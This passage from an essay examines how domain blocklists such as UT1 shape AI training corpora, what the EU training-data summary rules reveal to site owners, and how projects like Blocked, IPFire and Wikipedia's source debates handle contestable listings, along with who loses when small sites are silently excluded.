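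Suppose a large company trains on text it crawled from 30 million domains and has to name the top 3 million. If the forum would rank ten-millionth, it will be missing from the list whether the company used it or blocked it. The owner of a very large site could infer more from its absence, but still could not tell whether a blocklist, a quality filter or an opt-out was responsible.

This rule covers only what a company crawls itself or has others crawl for it. For public datasets that someone else compiled, such as Common Crawl, the company only has to name the large ones. A company that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore not have to list any domains.

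The template mentions "blacklists" only as one way to remove illegal content, and a general description is enough. It explicitly excludes "data selection practices". Much of what UT1 puts in its adult category is legal, so a developer who blocks the category is mostly selecting data. Under another question, however, a company that used only part of a large public dataset should indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". It could answer, for instance, that it had removed the sites on UT1's adult list, and the forum's owner would then know to check that list.

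The most promising provision for a small site is a voluntary one covering domains missing from the published list. The Commission recommends that, on request, companies tell people with a legitimate interest, including copyright owners, whether they scraped and trained on content from a particular site. The forum's owner could then find out whether a company had used the site but, if it hadn't, would not be told why.

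The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the office is now investigating whether the summaries comply. If it makes companies list the domain names, owners of large sites will learn much more about what companies included, but owners of small excluded sites will learn almost nothing new.

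### Lists that people can contest

Owners of wrongly blocked sites get more help when the block affects people's internet access. The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, runs Blocked, a project that checks whether internet providers' filters block a site and passes on complaints. Its public log, *Reported Sites*, lists the site, the network, the complaint and the current status.

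In late November 2026, the developer of a Norfolk tattoo studio's website complained that customers of the mobile network EE got a connection error instead of the page. The owner of pepvote.com, which runs votes for student unions, reported that Vodafone's filter had classified the site as phishing. The owner could quote the category and rule the filter had applied, and listed eight security services that rated the site clean.

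In early December the log listed 25 blocks affecting 16 sites. Eight had a date for the project's report to the network, and the networks had lifted two of those. The other 17 were on hold. The sample is too small, and some of the reports were too recent, to give a success rate. Not all the complaints were strong, and one person wanted a site unblocked to "play games".

The Blocked service works because somebody notices the problem and knows which network to ask. A similar service for open corpora could let a site owner enter a domain and see whether Common Crawl has visited it, whether UT1 lists it and which corpora contain it. Most of the information is already public, but it is spread across files that are too large for most people to search.

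IPFire, the firewall project that built its own blocklist after Shalla's closed, publishes the number of domains, false positives and dead domains for each outside list it draws on. Its figures for five lists, mostly of social-media sites, show 31,131 entries in total, including any duplicates, and no false positives. The lists may be that accurate, but a zero could also mean that nobody has reported a mistake. The dead-domain figures are more informative, ranging from 18% to 30% of each list, because a new owner could buy any of those domains and inherit the listing. A corpus developer could stop applying dead entries to new crawls but keep applying them to crawls made when the original sites were online.

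Wikipedia's editors keep the fullest public record of why they accept or reject sources. They debate whether a publication is reliable enough to cite on a public noticeboard, and a summary page lists their verdicts on frequently discussed sources, with links to the debates. In February 2017, a month after Beall's blog disappeared, they decided to generally prohibit citations of the *Daily Mail*. Anyone can read the arguments, see when the editors made them, and propose a new discussion if the publication changes. The verdicts have several grades, so editors can rate a doubtful source differently from a fraudulent one.

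Wikipedia's method depends on volunteers caring enough to argue. Many people have an opinion about the *Daily Mail*, but hardly anyone would discuss gardenforum.example or most other sites on UT1. The method would suit a short list of large websites or scientific journals, where one entry can remove a lot of text and somebody is likely to know the source well. For small sites, a lookup page and a correction form are more realistic.

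### Why nobody complains

Beall's entries were public accusations that could make publishers lose authors and fees. That gave MDPI a reason to write its long appeals and Frontiers a reason to complain to his university.

Leaving a site out of a training corpus does not damage its reputation, because nobody sees it happen. Nobody therefore has a reason to threaten Prigent or to send him a detailed rebuttal. This makes a blocklist for training data much safer for its curator than Beall's List was, but probably slower to improve.

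UT1 gets some corrections anyway because schools and firewalls use it too. When a teacher reports that the list blocks a harmless site, later corpora benefit from the correction. A list that a company compiled privately for training would have no such users, so it could contain the same mistakes for years without anyone complaining.

Most of the pressure on developers over training data concerns text they included. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the EU's rules are designed partly to help copyright owners make complaints of this kind. The owner of a wrongly included site may sue, but the owner of a wrongly excluded one probably never finds out, so a cautious company will tend to block too much.

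### Who loses when a site is missing

Site owners might not mind being excluded, since a model that has learned from the forum's pruning advice may answer questions without sending anyone to the forum. Many websites now ask AI crawlers to stay away. A site can also stay out of training data without necessarily disappearing from search results. OpenAI lets website owners block its training crawler while allowing its search crawler, and the EU code encourages companies that run search engines to make sure that opting out of training doesn't harm a site's place in search results.

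This is a good reply for most owners. It is weaker for a family-planning service or a charity that wants its advice to reach people and would be glad for a chatbot to pass it on. Also, unlike owners who opt out, owners of blocklisted sites are excluded without being asked.

Even if the owner is happy for a site to be excluded, people who use the model may lose something. A chatbot can probably draw on other sources to give a good answer about pruning an ordinary apple tree, but it may give a poor one about a rare local variety that only the forum's members grow. Similarly, if a filter removes têtu, a gay teenager in France who asks a chatbot for advice might get a worse answer, even if the magazine doesn't suffer.

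A chatbot that searches the web before answering can make up for some of this, since it can read the forum when someone asks a question. But the same blocklist can also affect search, as UT1 did in Octen-WebGR.

These users are less able to complain than the site's owner, who knows that the site exists and is harmless, and could in principle check whether a corpus contains it. A user sees only an answer and cannot know that a missing website would have improved it. The loss to each user may also be small, even if the total across all users is large.

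Researchers have had to look for such losses on users' behalf. The teams that audited C4 and OSCAR could do so because they could compare the text that a list flagged or removed with the surrounding text. According to the Commission's notice, one purpose of the summary is to help researchers criticise a model's training data, but the template does not require companies to give them anything comparable for a closed model.
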